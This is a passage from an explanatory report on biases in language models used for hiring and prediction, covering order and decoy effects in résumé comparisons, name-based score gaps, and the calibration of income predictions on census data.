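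All four open-weight models (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B) picked the stronger of two résumés significantly more often when it came second. The increase was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These two models picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first, so a better applicant could clearly lose her advantage because of the order. This doesn't quite establish the researchers' conclusion that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win, because the models could also declare a tie.

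The models also ranked lists of four résumés, with each list shown in all 24 possible orders. The strongest résumé was the most likely to win overall, but its chances were best when it was listed last and fell the closer it was to the top.

### What each answer format misses

The audit also had the models judge each résumé alone, in four formats: a yes or no, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, and a rubric that marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear. The table shows for how many of the 14 jobs the average judgement moved in the right direction after the largest changes to the résumé.

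| Model | Three required removed: yes/no | 1–5 | 0–100 | Three preferred added: yes/no | 1–5 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 14 |

Yes-or-no answers hide much of the effect of changing a résumé. For a backend software engineer role, MiniMax-M3 shortlisted every version of the résumé in every run, even the one without three required qualifications, although its average score for that version fell from 72.0 to 59.5. The low yes/no counts for added qualifications matter less, because the baseline résumé already met the requirements and deserved a yes.

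Scores did best, but the comparison favors them because any movement in the right direction counts, however small. Random variation alone would move a fine-grained score in the right direction about half the time, and Nemotron-3-Ultra's 9 out of 14 is not far above half.

The same score also means different things in different models. The researchers found the pass mark that best reproduced each model's yes-or-no decisions, which was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for the other two. A firm that switched models but kept a pass mark of 60 could end up with a very different shortlist.

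With the rubric, all four models reliably noticed added qualifications, but they detected the removal of required ones at rates from 26% (MiniMax-M3) to 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro). This is a problem for screening based on mandatory requirements, which depends on noticing when one is missing. Presenting candidates in pairs or lists makes the model compare them directly but introduces position bias.

Scoring avoids that problem only if the model reads each applicant separately. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models that score several documents in one prompt. After the documents were reordered, five trained scorers of nearly equal ranking quality kept different sets above a threshold, with an overlap of 0.66 to 0.84. A firm that puts ten CVs in each prompt to save money would run a similar risk.

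Order can matter even with one applicant per prompt. In *On Psychology of AI* (2025), models rated candidates described by the same adjectives in different orders. Where the ratings differed, every model favoured the version with the negative traits first and the positive ones last. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that grades depended on the order in which the prompt listed the possible scores. Telling models to ignore that order left the bias at 99% of its original size.

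A single score can also change with the applicant's name. *Can AI Judge You?* tested this by giving each résumé 80 Indian names, some with surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have constitutional protection in India. The surname group had no statistically significant effect on scores or shortlisting. Some individual gaps were large. GPT-OSS-120B scored one weakened software résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar (which the audit classified as a Scheduled Caste or Tribe surname) and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. But the researchers picked out these cases afterwards, and other gaps favoured the opposite group, so they are better evidence of unstable scores than of caste bias.

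A parallel test with names associated with five ethnic groups in the United States found 29 significant differences between groups in Nemotron-3-Ultra and none in the other three models. For one orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, Nemotron-3-Ultra's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

### Why some studies favour the first candidate and others the last

Some studies found that models favour earlier options instead of later ones. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, first-listed candidates gained an average of 0.11 places in rankings by five models, and BiasBuster's models also favoured early options. Rozado (2026) also reports that candidate order influenced models' selections. By contrast, in shopping experiments in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), GPT-5 was about 31 percentage points less likely to choose a product if it was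 listed first of three.

The effect of order differs between models. *BayesJudge* (2026) ran the swap test on three models with the same set of summaries. Where the order affected the verdict, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794 cases and whichever came first in one. GPT-4o-mini chose the second in 273 cases and the first in 27, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was closer to even, at 68 and 38.

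The direction of this bias can also vary within a single model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer in 21 of 29 questions.

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, found that whether a model favours the first or second candidate can depend on how good the candidates are. They had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B compare résumés of similar quality, grouped into four tiers from best to weak. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku favoured the first candidate in the best tier and the second in the other three. Llama 3 8B favoured the first in the top two tiers and the second in the bottom two. Two studies of the same model could therefore find opposite biases because one used better candidates.

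Yin and colleagues suggest that a model compares each option with an implicit standard learned in training, then inflates options above that standard and penalises those below it. This explanation might fit *Can AI Judge You?*, whose résumés start from the minimum requirements, but nobody has tested the connection. It doesn't account for all of Yin and colleagues' own data, because GPT-4o-mini preferred the middle candidate in lists of three in three of the four tiers.

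The order of candidates may not bias a model in a consistent direction. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, studied models that return a probability for each listed option instead of writing text. They estimated a model's overall preference for each position and removed it from the answers, but the correction did not reduce the damage from reordering. This suggests that the damage came mainly from how the order interacted with each question. If hiring models behave similarly, an employer can't fix the problem by adjusting for a general preference for, say, the last candidate.

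Some of the disagreement also comes from differences in what researchers measure. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many recommenders do better when the matching résumé is near the start of a list. This measures how well a model finds the right person, and a model could do worse on later résumés because it reads the end of a long prompt poorly, even if it has no preference for early candidates.

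### Ties or real mistakes?

Position bias would do less harm if it only settled ties. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that models express indifference through order effects when they have to choose, for example by always answering "A", and finds that these effects are rarer in larger models. An employer would lose nothing if a model always picked the first of two equally good candidates, but a candidate who was always listed second would be at a disadvantage.

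Yin and colleagues tell ties from mistakes by raising the temperature, so that the model's answers vary. Suppose a model values candidate a at 5 and candidate b at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whoever comes first. At temperature 0 the first candidate always wins, so the model looks indifferent. If random noise between −0.4 and 0.4 is also added to the first candidate's value, a wins 62.5% of the time when first, and b wins 87.5% of the time when first. Over both orders b wins 62.5% of the comparisons, which shows that the model prefers b.

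At temperature 1, some résumé pairs that had looked tied did show such a preference, and in one case the model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other. So the order can make a model reject the candidate it would otherwise prefer. But these pairs were deliberately close. *Can AI Judge You?* is stronger evidence that position bias causes real mistakes, because its résumés differed in relevant qualifications and the order still mattered.

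### How a weaker candidate can change the choice

The attraction effect occurs when adding a weaker candidate, the decoy, makes people more likely to choose one candidate, the target, over another, the competitor. The target and the competitor each have an advantage over the other. The decoy is worse than the target in every respect but worse than the competitor only in some. Researchers first documented the effect in consumers in 1982, and Scott Highhouse found it in people's hiring decisions in 1996.

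Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested it in models. Their candidates for a nursing job had the following experience:

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The prompt stated that both skills were equally important, so the target and the competitor were equally qualified. The decoy had one year less experience than the target in each skill. Compared with the competitor, it had four years less experience in clinical decision-making but two years more in patient care. Nobody should hire the decoy, and its application provides no information about the other two candidates.

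The effect breaks a rule called regularity, which states that adding an option should never raise another option's chance of being chosen:

P(target, with decoy present) ≤ P(target, without decoy)

The study measured bias as the left side minus the right, so a positive number means an attraction effect. This test is demanding because the target's own chance of being chosen must rise. Suppose the target and competitor start at 50% each, and adding the decoy changes the split to 48% for the target, 42% for the competitor and 10% for the decoy. The odds between the first two have shifted in the target's favour, which breaks the stricter rule that irrelevant alternatives should not change those odds. But the target's own chance has fallen, so the study would not count this as an attraction effect.

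### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did

Valkanova and Yordanov used six jobs: nurse, welder, house cleaner, full-stack developer, mechanical engineer and social psychologist. For GPT-3.5, they read the probability of each choice directly from the model. For GPT-4, they collected 100 answers for each of the six possible orders of three candidates.

The decoy raised the target's chances in all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and in five with GPT-4, and the average effect was larger with GPT-4. GPT-4's exception was the mechanical engineer job, where the target had a PhD and three years of design experience, the competitor had a bachelor's degree and six years, and the decoy had a master's degree and two years. When the researchers gave the decoy the same degree as the target, GPT-4 showed the effect in this job too.

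The decoy's effect depended on its qualifications, which helps to rule out the explanation that any third candidate would have done the same. A decoy worse than the competitor, but not clearly worse than the target, helped the competitor, and a decoy worse than both had little influence. GPT-4 also seemed to favour compromises. Adding a third candidate with one year of the first skill and eight of the second raised the chances of the target, who had three and six and so became the middle option.

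The decoy's gender mattered for GPT-3.5, although the prompt conveyed it only through "his" or "her". The target and competitor always had opposite genders in this test, and the decoy helped the target only when it had the same gender as the target. In two jobs, a male decoy lowered a female target's chances. GPT-4 showed no significant overall difference, though the decoy's gender seemed to matter in three of the six jobs. With so few jobs, such differences between jobs may be due to chance.

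The researchers then added a warning that explained the effect, gave an example of a biased choice and recommended ways to avoid it. On average, the warning did not significantly reduce the bias in either model. In GPT-4, it reduced or even reversed the effect for the house cleaner and the social psychologist but slightly increased it for the other jobs. Changing the description of the recruiter's role made no significant difference either. These tests are weak because, with six jobs, only a large and consistent improvement would have reached the study's 1% significance level, but they do show that even a detailed warning does not reliably reduce the bias.

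It is less clear whether a decoy harms the employer. The target and competitor were equally qualified by design, so either would have been a fine hire, and the harm fell on the competitor. The study did not test whether a decoy can make a model prefer a worse candidate to a better one.

Decoys could easily turn up in practice. An applicant's old CV may still be in the database beside the new one, and is usually worse in every respect. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could also submit a second, inferior CV under another name to make the real one look better.

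Nobody appears to have published a replication of this hiring experiment on newer models by December 2026. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports the closest recent test, in which the decision model Jev chose the right category for texts such as customers' questions to a bank. Adding a third category always shifted the odds between the right category and its strongest rival. Even an unrelated category that received almost no probability shifted them by roughly a fifth to a quarter.

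However, adding an option that resembled the wrong answer lowered that answer's probability, much as two similar candidates might split a vote, whereas the attraction effect predicts an increase. The added options were similar to an existing one but not plainly inferior to it, so the result doesn't contradict the hiring experiment. It is unknown whether the nursing decoy would sway today's strongest models.

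### Averaging over every order

The most thorough cure for position bias is to ask the question in every possible order and average the results. With K candidates there are K! orders (K × (K − 1) × … × 1), and candidate i's final share is:

p(i) = (1 / K!) × the sum of p(i, in order π) over all orders π

For every order in this sum, there is another in which any two given candidates have swapped places and the others have not moved. If the two are identical, any advantage one gets from a position in the first order goes to the other in the second, so their total shares are equal whichever positions the model prefers.

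Running a model on every possible order takes 2 runs for two candidates, 24 for four and 3,628,800 for ten. An employer with a long list can therefore use only a sample of orders. Liu and colleagues measured how much this helps on exam questions, sorting requests and web tasks. They compared a small model's average accuracy with the share of questions it got right in every order they tried. The gap was 10.4 percentage points with a single run per question, 7.0 when the model averaged two random orders, 5.0 with four and 3.5 with eight. The gap was wider for longer lists. In one task, it grew from 0.8 points with 4 options to 11.0 with 60 when the model did no averaging.

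The researchers also tested tree attention, a change to the model itself that makes it process each option separately from the others. This removed order effects completely in a single run, and average accuracy did not fall when they trained the model that way. Most employers can't use tree attention because they can't modify the model.

Averaging also can't restore information lost to position bias. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) gives an example of a model that picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of content and otherwise picks the better kind of item 90% of the time. Over both orders, the better kind wins 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58% of the time. The average favours neither position, but it makes a 90% preference look like a 58% one. If the model always picked the first item, every comparison would end in a draw. Yin and colleagues recommend many runs at a higher temperature for this reason.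 They also note that shuffling the candidates once only randomizes who benefits.

Averaging over candidate orders does not remove the attraction effect, because the decoy is present in every order. Its position changes, but the target, unlike the competitor, always has a plainly worse candidate to be compared with. Valkanova and Yordanov averaged over all six orders in their experiment and still found the effect.

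To remove the decoy effect, an employer has to keep the decoy out of the comparison. Merging duplicate applications removes old CVs, and a simple rule can exclude anyone who doesn't meet a mandatory requirement. Judging each applicant separately removes the comparison altogether, but may reduce accuracy. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option instead of having it choose from a list, adding options had almost no effect on the results, but Jev picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often.

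## Predicting income from census data, and how sure the model is

Researchers can check a model's income predictions against census surveys, which record what people earn along with their age, education and occupation. They can hide the income, ask the model whether it is above $50,000 a year, and compare the answer with the record. A model's choices between job applicants are harder to check. Researchers can test whether those choices are consistent but seldom whether they are right, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

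Two other features helped make income prediction a standard test. The respondents represent a real population, so researchers can compare a model's probabilities with actual frequencies among Americans. The profile also doesn't fully determine income, since two electricians with the same age, schooling and hours may earn $45,000 and $60,000. Even the best possible model should therefore be unsure about many people's incomes, whereas a perfect model would be certain of every answer on a school exam. An employer who asks whether an applicant will do well in a job faces the same kind of uncertainty.

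### Adult and ACSIncome

The test began with Adult, a dataset that Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi released in 1996. It has 48,842 records from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey, each with 14 details about one person. These include sex and race, which attracted researchers who study whether algorithms treat groups fairly. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found more than 300 fairness papers that used the dataset.

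They also found that the $50,000 threshold makes it misleading to compare accuracy across groups. The threshold was high, since the median US income in 1994 was $26,000. About 24% of people earned more than $50,000, but only 12% of Black people and 11% of women did, so a program that answers "no" for every woman is right about 89% of the time. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, was right for 85% of people in Adult, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. It was more accurate for these disadvantaged groups because so few of them earned over $50,000, which made their answers easier to guess.

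Ding and colleagues built a replacement called ACSIncome from the American Community Survey, a much larger census survey. The 2018 version has 1,664,500 records, each giving ten details about a person over 16 who usually worked at least an hour a week and earned at least $100. They kept the $50,000 cutoff so that ACSIncome could stand in for Adult, but by 2018 about 37% of the people in the data earned more than that.

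Answering "no" for everyone in ACSIncome is right 63.1% of the time. Logistic regression reached 77.1%, and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, reached 79.7%. Ding and colleagues believe that well-tuned trees do nearly as well as any method can with these ten details. If so, any method will misjudge nearly a fifth of the people, and a good one should give many of them middling probabilities.

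### From a survey record to a risk score

In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, André Cruz, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner turned ACSIncome into prompts with a software package called folktexts. Each prompt begins by explaining that the data describe someone who answered a survey of US residents in 2018. The date and place matter because the same job and schooling implied a different chance of earning $50,000 in 1994, and no score can be right for both years. The prompt then gives one line for each detail. For an invented person, with the wording slightly shortened, the lines would be:

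| Column in the survey file | Line in the prompt |
|---|---|
| AGEP | Age: 42 years old |
| COW | Employment: works for a non-profit organisation |
| SCHL | Highest grade completed: 12th grade |
| MAR | Marital status: married |
| OCCP | Occupation: human resources manager |
| POBP | Place of birth: New Zealand |
| RELP | Relationship to the main respondent: husband or wife |
| WKHP | Usual hours worked per week: 40 |
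| SEX | Sex: female |
| RAC1P | Race: Black or African American |

Last comes the census question about the person's total income in the past 12 months, with two options, A for below $50,000 and B for above. The researchers asked it again with the options swapped, so that A meant above. The risk score is the usual ratio of the two letters' probabilities, averaged over both orders:

r = ½ × [P₁(B) / (P₁(A) + P₁(B)) + P₂(A) / (P₂(A) + P₂(B))]

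P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities in the first and second orders. Suppose the model gives A 0.30 and B 0.50 in the first order, and A 0.60 and B 0.20 in the second. The two ratios are 0.625 and 0.75, so the model leans somewhat towards the letter A. The risk score is 0.69.

Dividing by the sum guarantees a number between 0 and 1, but nothing in the calculation makes 0.69 a true probability. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) uses the same kind of formula to predict patients' deaths and warns that the result is not a calibrated risk.

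### Calibration and ranking

Scores are calibrated when they match real frequencies. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers usually sort people into ten groups by score, from 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. They then compare the average score in each group with the actual share of high earners. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

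ECE = sum over groups of (n_g / n) × |y_g − r_g|

Here n_g is the number of people in group g, n is the total, y_g is the share of high earners in the group and r_g is its average score. An example with 100 people and only three groups shows how it works:

| Score given to everyone in the group | People | High earners | Actual share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
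| 0.9 | 40 | 24 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18. This model is overconfident because its low scores are too low and its high scores are too high.

AUC is a separate measure of how well the model ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen high earner has a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 40 high earners and 60 low earners in the example make 2,400 pairs. The high earner has the higher score in 1,312 of them and the two tie in 736, so the AUC is (1,312 + 368) / 2,400 = 0.70.

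If the model had given the three groups scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the ECE would have been zero and the AUC still 0.70. So a model can rank people well and be badly calibrated. A model that gave everyone in ACSIncome a score of 0.37 would be calibrated but unable to rank them.

Census data also limit what a calibration test can show. The survey records whether a person earned more than $50,000, not how likely that was for someone with that profile. As *ProbabilityBench* (2026) points out, exact probabilities are unavailable in real data, so researchers can check scores only for groups. A group's average score can be accurate even when some members' scores are far too high.

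### What 17 models did in 2024

The folktexts researchers tested 17 language models on data from 160,000 people in ACSIncome. The models were GPT-4o mini and 16 base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and Gemma. The researchers gave them no examples with answers. For comparison, they trained logistic regression and XGBoost, a gradient-boosted tree program, on data from another 1.5 million people. All the language models are now old, so the results describe how models behaved in 2024.

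The table shows a selection. "Letter" is the multiple-choice question, and "number" is a second prompt that asked the model to state a probability.

| Model | ECE, letter | AUC, letter | Correct, letter | ECE, number | AUC, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (tuned) | 0.24 | 0.85 | 74% | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.86 | 70% | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.27 | 0.86 | 69% | 0.25 | 0.84 |
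| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.85 | 68% | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.21 | 0.85 | 76% | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Yi 34B, base | 0.25 | 0.85 | 62% | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Yi 34B, tuned | 0.19 | 0.86 | 72% | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 7B, tuned | 0.61 | 0.84 | 37% | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | 0.79 | 74% | – | – |
| XGBoost | 0.00 | 0.90 | 82% | – | – |

With the letter question, 14 of the 17 models ranked people better than logistic regression did, even though they had seen no answers. None matched XGBoost. But only three classified more people correctly than logistic regression did, and seven were less accurate than answering "no" for everyone, which is correct for 63% of people.

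The reason is poor calibration. A yes-or-no decision depends on whether the score is above 0.5, and many models rank people well but give some of them scores on the wrong side of 0.5. In the most extreme case, the tuned Gemma models answered "above $50,000" with great confidence for practically everyone, so their ECE was close to 0.63, the value that a score of 1 for every person would produce.

Base models gave almost everyone scores close to 0.5, whereas tuned models often gave scores near 0 or 1. The researchers measured overconfidence and underconfidence by comparing a model's average confidence with its accuracy, counting a score of 0.2 as 80% confidence in "no". The base version of Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 percentage points, and the tuned version was overconfident by 22. Both had an AUC of 0.86, so tuning changed how sure the model was without improving its ranking of people.

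With the letter question, tuning raised ECE in six of the eight pairs of base and tuned models but lowered it in Yi 34B and, slightly, in Mixtral 8x7B. In those two pairs, tuning replaced a large error in one direction with a somewhat smaller one.

Strong evidence could justify a model's confidence, so the researchers also varied how much information the prompt gave. They began with place of birth and race, which are weak predictors of income, and added two more details at a time. Both versions of Mixtral 8x7B were appropriately less confident when they had less information. But the tuned version's scores were much more spread out at every stage, with a standard deviation between 0.16 and 0.41, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the base version.

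### Asking for a number instead

Asking for a numerical probability lowered the ECE of eight of the nine tuned models. GPT-4o mini improved the most in relative terms, from 0.24 to 0.05, and its accuracy rose from 74% to 78%. The tuned models were no longer generally overconfident. The base models' results were mixed, and Mistral 7B's ECE rose from 0.20 to 0.36.

Most models ranked people slightly less well when asked for a number. They tended to use only a few different numbers, so many people tied, and a tie between a high earner and a low earner doesn't show who should rank higher. *VRLLM* (2026) describes the same limit in newer models that classify financial transactions. An employer who wants a top ten may therefore do better with the letter question, while asking for a number may be better for estimating an applicant's actual chances.

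GPT-4o mini's ECE of 0.05 on income didn't carry over to two other questions. With the number prompt, its ECE was 0.23 on whether people had a job and 0.22 on whether they had recently moved house. Llama 3 70B had the opposite pattern, with 0.25 on income and 0.05 on employment. For each of the five census questions in the study, at least one model was well calibrated, but not always the same one. A user can't tell which model to trust on a new question without testing them on some people whose answers are known.

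Stated probabilities may also be inconsistent. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (Nan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models can give conflicting answers when asked whether something will happen and whether it won't. The paper's method has the model compare two versions of a profile, with and without one detail, and then combines the effects of all the details. For example, a person who starts with a 25% chance has odds of 1 to 3. A degree that triples the odds and short working hours that halve them would make the odds 1 to 2, or about 33%. On Adult and three other datasets, this method predicted outcomes better than asking the model directly.

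### Different errors for different groups

A model can be calibrated overall but give one group scores that are too low. In the 2024 tests, the clearest cases were the tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, which gave Black people scores that were on average 0.17 and 0.13 lower, respectively, than those of Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. A cut-off of 0.5 would misclassify more Black high earners as low earners. The other models had smaller differences, and GPT-4o mini's shrank when the prompt asked for a number.

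In the base models, the average error was in the opposite direction and favoured Black people. The researchers suggest that overconfidence and underconfidence could explain both patterns. Suppose half of one group and 30% of another earn more than $50,000, and an underconfident model gives everyone a 0.4 probability of doing so. The richer group's scores are then 0.1 too low on average and the poorer group's 0.1 too high. If tuning pushes the scores towards 0 and 1, people who look like high earners get scores that are too high, and more of them belong to the richer group.

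This would mean that a racial gap can arise without the model relying much on race. A test of each detail's influence fits that explanation. The researchers shuffled one detail at a time among the profiles and measured how much the AUC fell. On average, race mattered least of the ten details. But the test measures only effects on ranking, so it could miss a modest shift in one group's scores.

Fixing calibration would not make all error rates equal across groups. Ding and colleagues' tree models correctly identified 66.5% of White high earners in ACSIncome but only 51.7% of Black ones. When two groups have different shares of high earners, an imperfect model that is calibrated for each group cannot also have the same false positive and false negative rates in both.

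### When can a user trust the scores?

Income was one of the easier things to predict. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested four models on 316 questions from 31 datasets, covering subjects from medicine to transport. GPT-4o mini's AUC on the datasets' main questions had a median of 0.72 and ranged from above 0.9 to no better than guessing. The model's median ECE was 0.24.

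A model's performance on one question was a poor guide to its performance on another, even in the same dataset. Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's AUC was between datasets, and the rest was between questions about the same people or things. So an employer can't assume that a model that predicts income well from a CV will also predict who stays in a job. Opinions seem even harder to predict. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), none of four models beat a simple table of typical answers by demographic group at predicting how individuals answered a US social survey.

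Ren and colleagues looked for warning signs that a user could check without knowing any outcomes. Asking the model to rate its own skill was uninformative for the smaller models and somewhat informative for GPT-4o. The spread of the scores was a better guide, since a model that gives nearly everyone the same score probably can't tell them apart. In tasks where GPT-4o mini's scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, its average AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.72 overall.

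This is consistent with the finding that tuned models spread their scores too widely, because that finding concerned calibration, and spread is a sign of good ranking. In many tasks, the model was most accurate for people with scores near 0 or 1, even when those scores overstated its accuracy. A firm could therefore send applicants with middling scores to a human recruiter, as long as it did not take a score of 0.95 to mean a 95% chance.

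Ren and colleagues also found that on many tasks the model's scores were all off in the same direction, either too high or too low, so "overconfident" is often the wrong description. The model identified the details that mattered but over- or underestimated how common the outcome was.

### Newer models and reasoning

Late-2026 models have come close to trained statistical methods on similar data. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 32 tasks from six US household surveys, including predictions of future earnings. Its prompts included each household's recent history, which ACSIncome lacks. XGBoost, trained separately for each task, had an average rank of 3.4, and the best language model, Claude Fable 5.1, had 3.8, a difference within the margin of error. XGBoost had a clearer lead on tasks with numerical answers, where its error was 19% lower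 than that of assuming no change, compared with 12% lower for Fable 5.1.

The models did no worse on survey data released after their training data ended, which is evidence against memorisation. Older tests could not rule out memorisation because they used Adult and ACSIncome, public datasets that may have been in the training text.

The same study found a pattern that resembles overconfidence. Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted that 94% to 100% of unemployed people would still be unemployed a month later, but only half were. In five of nine tasks with categorical answers, GPT-6 Astra chose the most common category every time.

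But a model can predict the same outcome for everyone without being overconfident. If it correctly gives each person a 55% chance of staying unemployed, "unemployed" is its best single guess for all of them. Huang and colleagues asked for a category in these tasks, so their results don't measure how sure the models were. The results illustrate how asking for one answer can turn a small difference in probability into the same prediction for everyone.

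Written-out reasoning doesn't reliably make a model's confidence more accurate. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that reasoning models were overconfident on hard questions, typically with stated confidence above 85%. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that letting small models reason for longer could raise their confidence more than their accuracy, but doesn't present this as a general law.

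Those experiments used questions with one right answer. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used questions on which people disagree, so a good model should spread its probability over several answers. Predicting income is closer to this kind of problem. Long reasoning largely determined which answer the model rated most likely, but had much less effect on how it spread the probability. If that holds for income, reasoning could help a model decide that a person probably earns more than $50,000 without helping it distinguish a 60% chance from a 95% chance.

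*Scalable Delphi* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. In it, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated how often AI systems would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, with calibration errors of only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. But estimating a success rate for a set of tasks is quite different from judging one person. None of these studies repeated the ACSIncome calibration test on a 2026 reasoning model, so the size of the error in today's strongest models is unknown.

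### Is overconfidence a human bias or a result of training?

Poor calibration is a cognitive bias in the sense that it is a pattern in a model's answers. People are often overconfident too, but the way developers train models is a more direct explanation for the models' overconfidence.

Suppose 60% of people with a certain profile earn more than $50,000, and let q be the probability a model gives to "above". In pretraining, the model learns to predict real text, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. If the text reflected the true frequencies, the average penalty would be

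−0.6 ln(q) − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.6. Now suppose later training gives the model one point for each correct answer. Its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest at q = 1. The first kind of training favours the true frequency. The second favours complete certainty, even though the answer will be wrong 40% of the time.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes a general version of this argument and tests it on Qwen3-4B, a small tuned model, by further training copies of it on the same data in different ways. Training the model to predict correct answers, with the same kind of penalty as in pretraining, cut its average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. Two methods based on rewards or preferences made its confidence less reliable. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), adding a reward for accurate confidence improved calibration on new tasks, whereas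 ordinary reasoning training substantially worsened it. Developers can therefore reduce overconfidence by changing what they reward.

This theory explains the difference between base and tuned models better than it explains the base models' errors. The base models had only the kind of training that should favour true frequencies, yet their ECE on the letter question was between 0.14 and 0.25. This is probably because pretraining matches a model to its training text, which is not a representative sample of American incomes. The theory also does not explain why the scores were all too high or all too low on many of Ren and colleagues' tasks.

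Models that state their confidence in words may be overconfident because they imitate people, according to earlier work cited in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). The paper itself traces overconfidence in tuned models to how they assess answers they have already given. Neither explanation fits the letter question, in which the model states no confidence and has no earlier answer to assess. Tuned models were also less overconfident when they had to give a probability as a number, which is where imitation should have the most influence. On present evidence, training explains the overconfidence in the income test better than a copied human error does. The 2024 study did not have people judge the same profiles, so it offers no direct comparison.

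### Is predicting a census answer relevant to decisions?

One objection to all these tests is that nobody gains or loses anything when a model guesses a census answer. Employers don't choose people by whether they earned more than $50,000 last year. Ding and colleagues built ACSIncome to compare prediction methods, a purpose they distinguish from studying inequality itself. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner caution in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* that good calibration provides little information about the effects a score would have in use.

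Still, many decisions need a probability. Suppose a training place costs an employer $3,000 and brings in $5,000 if the worker stays for a year. The employer profits on average only if the worker's chance of staying is above 60%. If a model estimates 90% when the true chance is 50%, the employer loses an average of $500 per place. AUC can't reveal this mistake, because the model may still rank the workers correctly. But if the employer has to fill ten places regardless, it needs only the ranking, so calibration matters less.

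Even a product built to return probabilities can need its cut-off adjusted. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) found this for the yes-or-no probabilities from Jev, a decision model. On a test of spotting unfair terms of service, adjusting the cut-off raised a combined accuracy measure from 0.50 to 0.75. A firm needs cases with known outcomes to make such an adjustment.

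In real decisions, those outcomes are rarely known for everyone. *JevRisk* (2026) used versions of Jev to predict which borrowers from two lenders would fail to repay, and reached an AUC of only 0.62 to 0.65, perhaps because loan repayment is harder to predict than income. The data from one of the lenders, Lending Club, cover only loans it issued, so they can't show whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Employers have the same gap in their records, because they learn how well people perform only after hiring them. A model calibrated on past hires may therefore be wrong about the applicants the firm used to reject.

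## Group generalisations that are accurate, exaggerated or invented

A model that predicts a stranger's income from a census profile has to generalise from people with similar details. When one of those details is sex or race, the generalisation can be accurate, exaggerated or invented. It is accurate if the model's predictions differ between two groups by as much as the groups really differ, exaggerated if the predictions differ by more, and invented if the predictions differ but the groups don't. Telling these apart requires facts about the groups. An audit that swaps the names on identical CVs can show that a model treats men and women differently, but not whether it has exaggerated a real difference or invented one.

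### Two measures of a gap

The Adult data record who earned more than $50,000, so researchers can compare the gap in a model's predictions with the real one. They count "above $50,000" as the favourable prediction and mostly use two measures. The statistical parity difference is the gap between two groups in the share of people who receive the favourable prediction:

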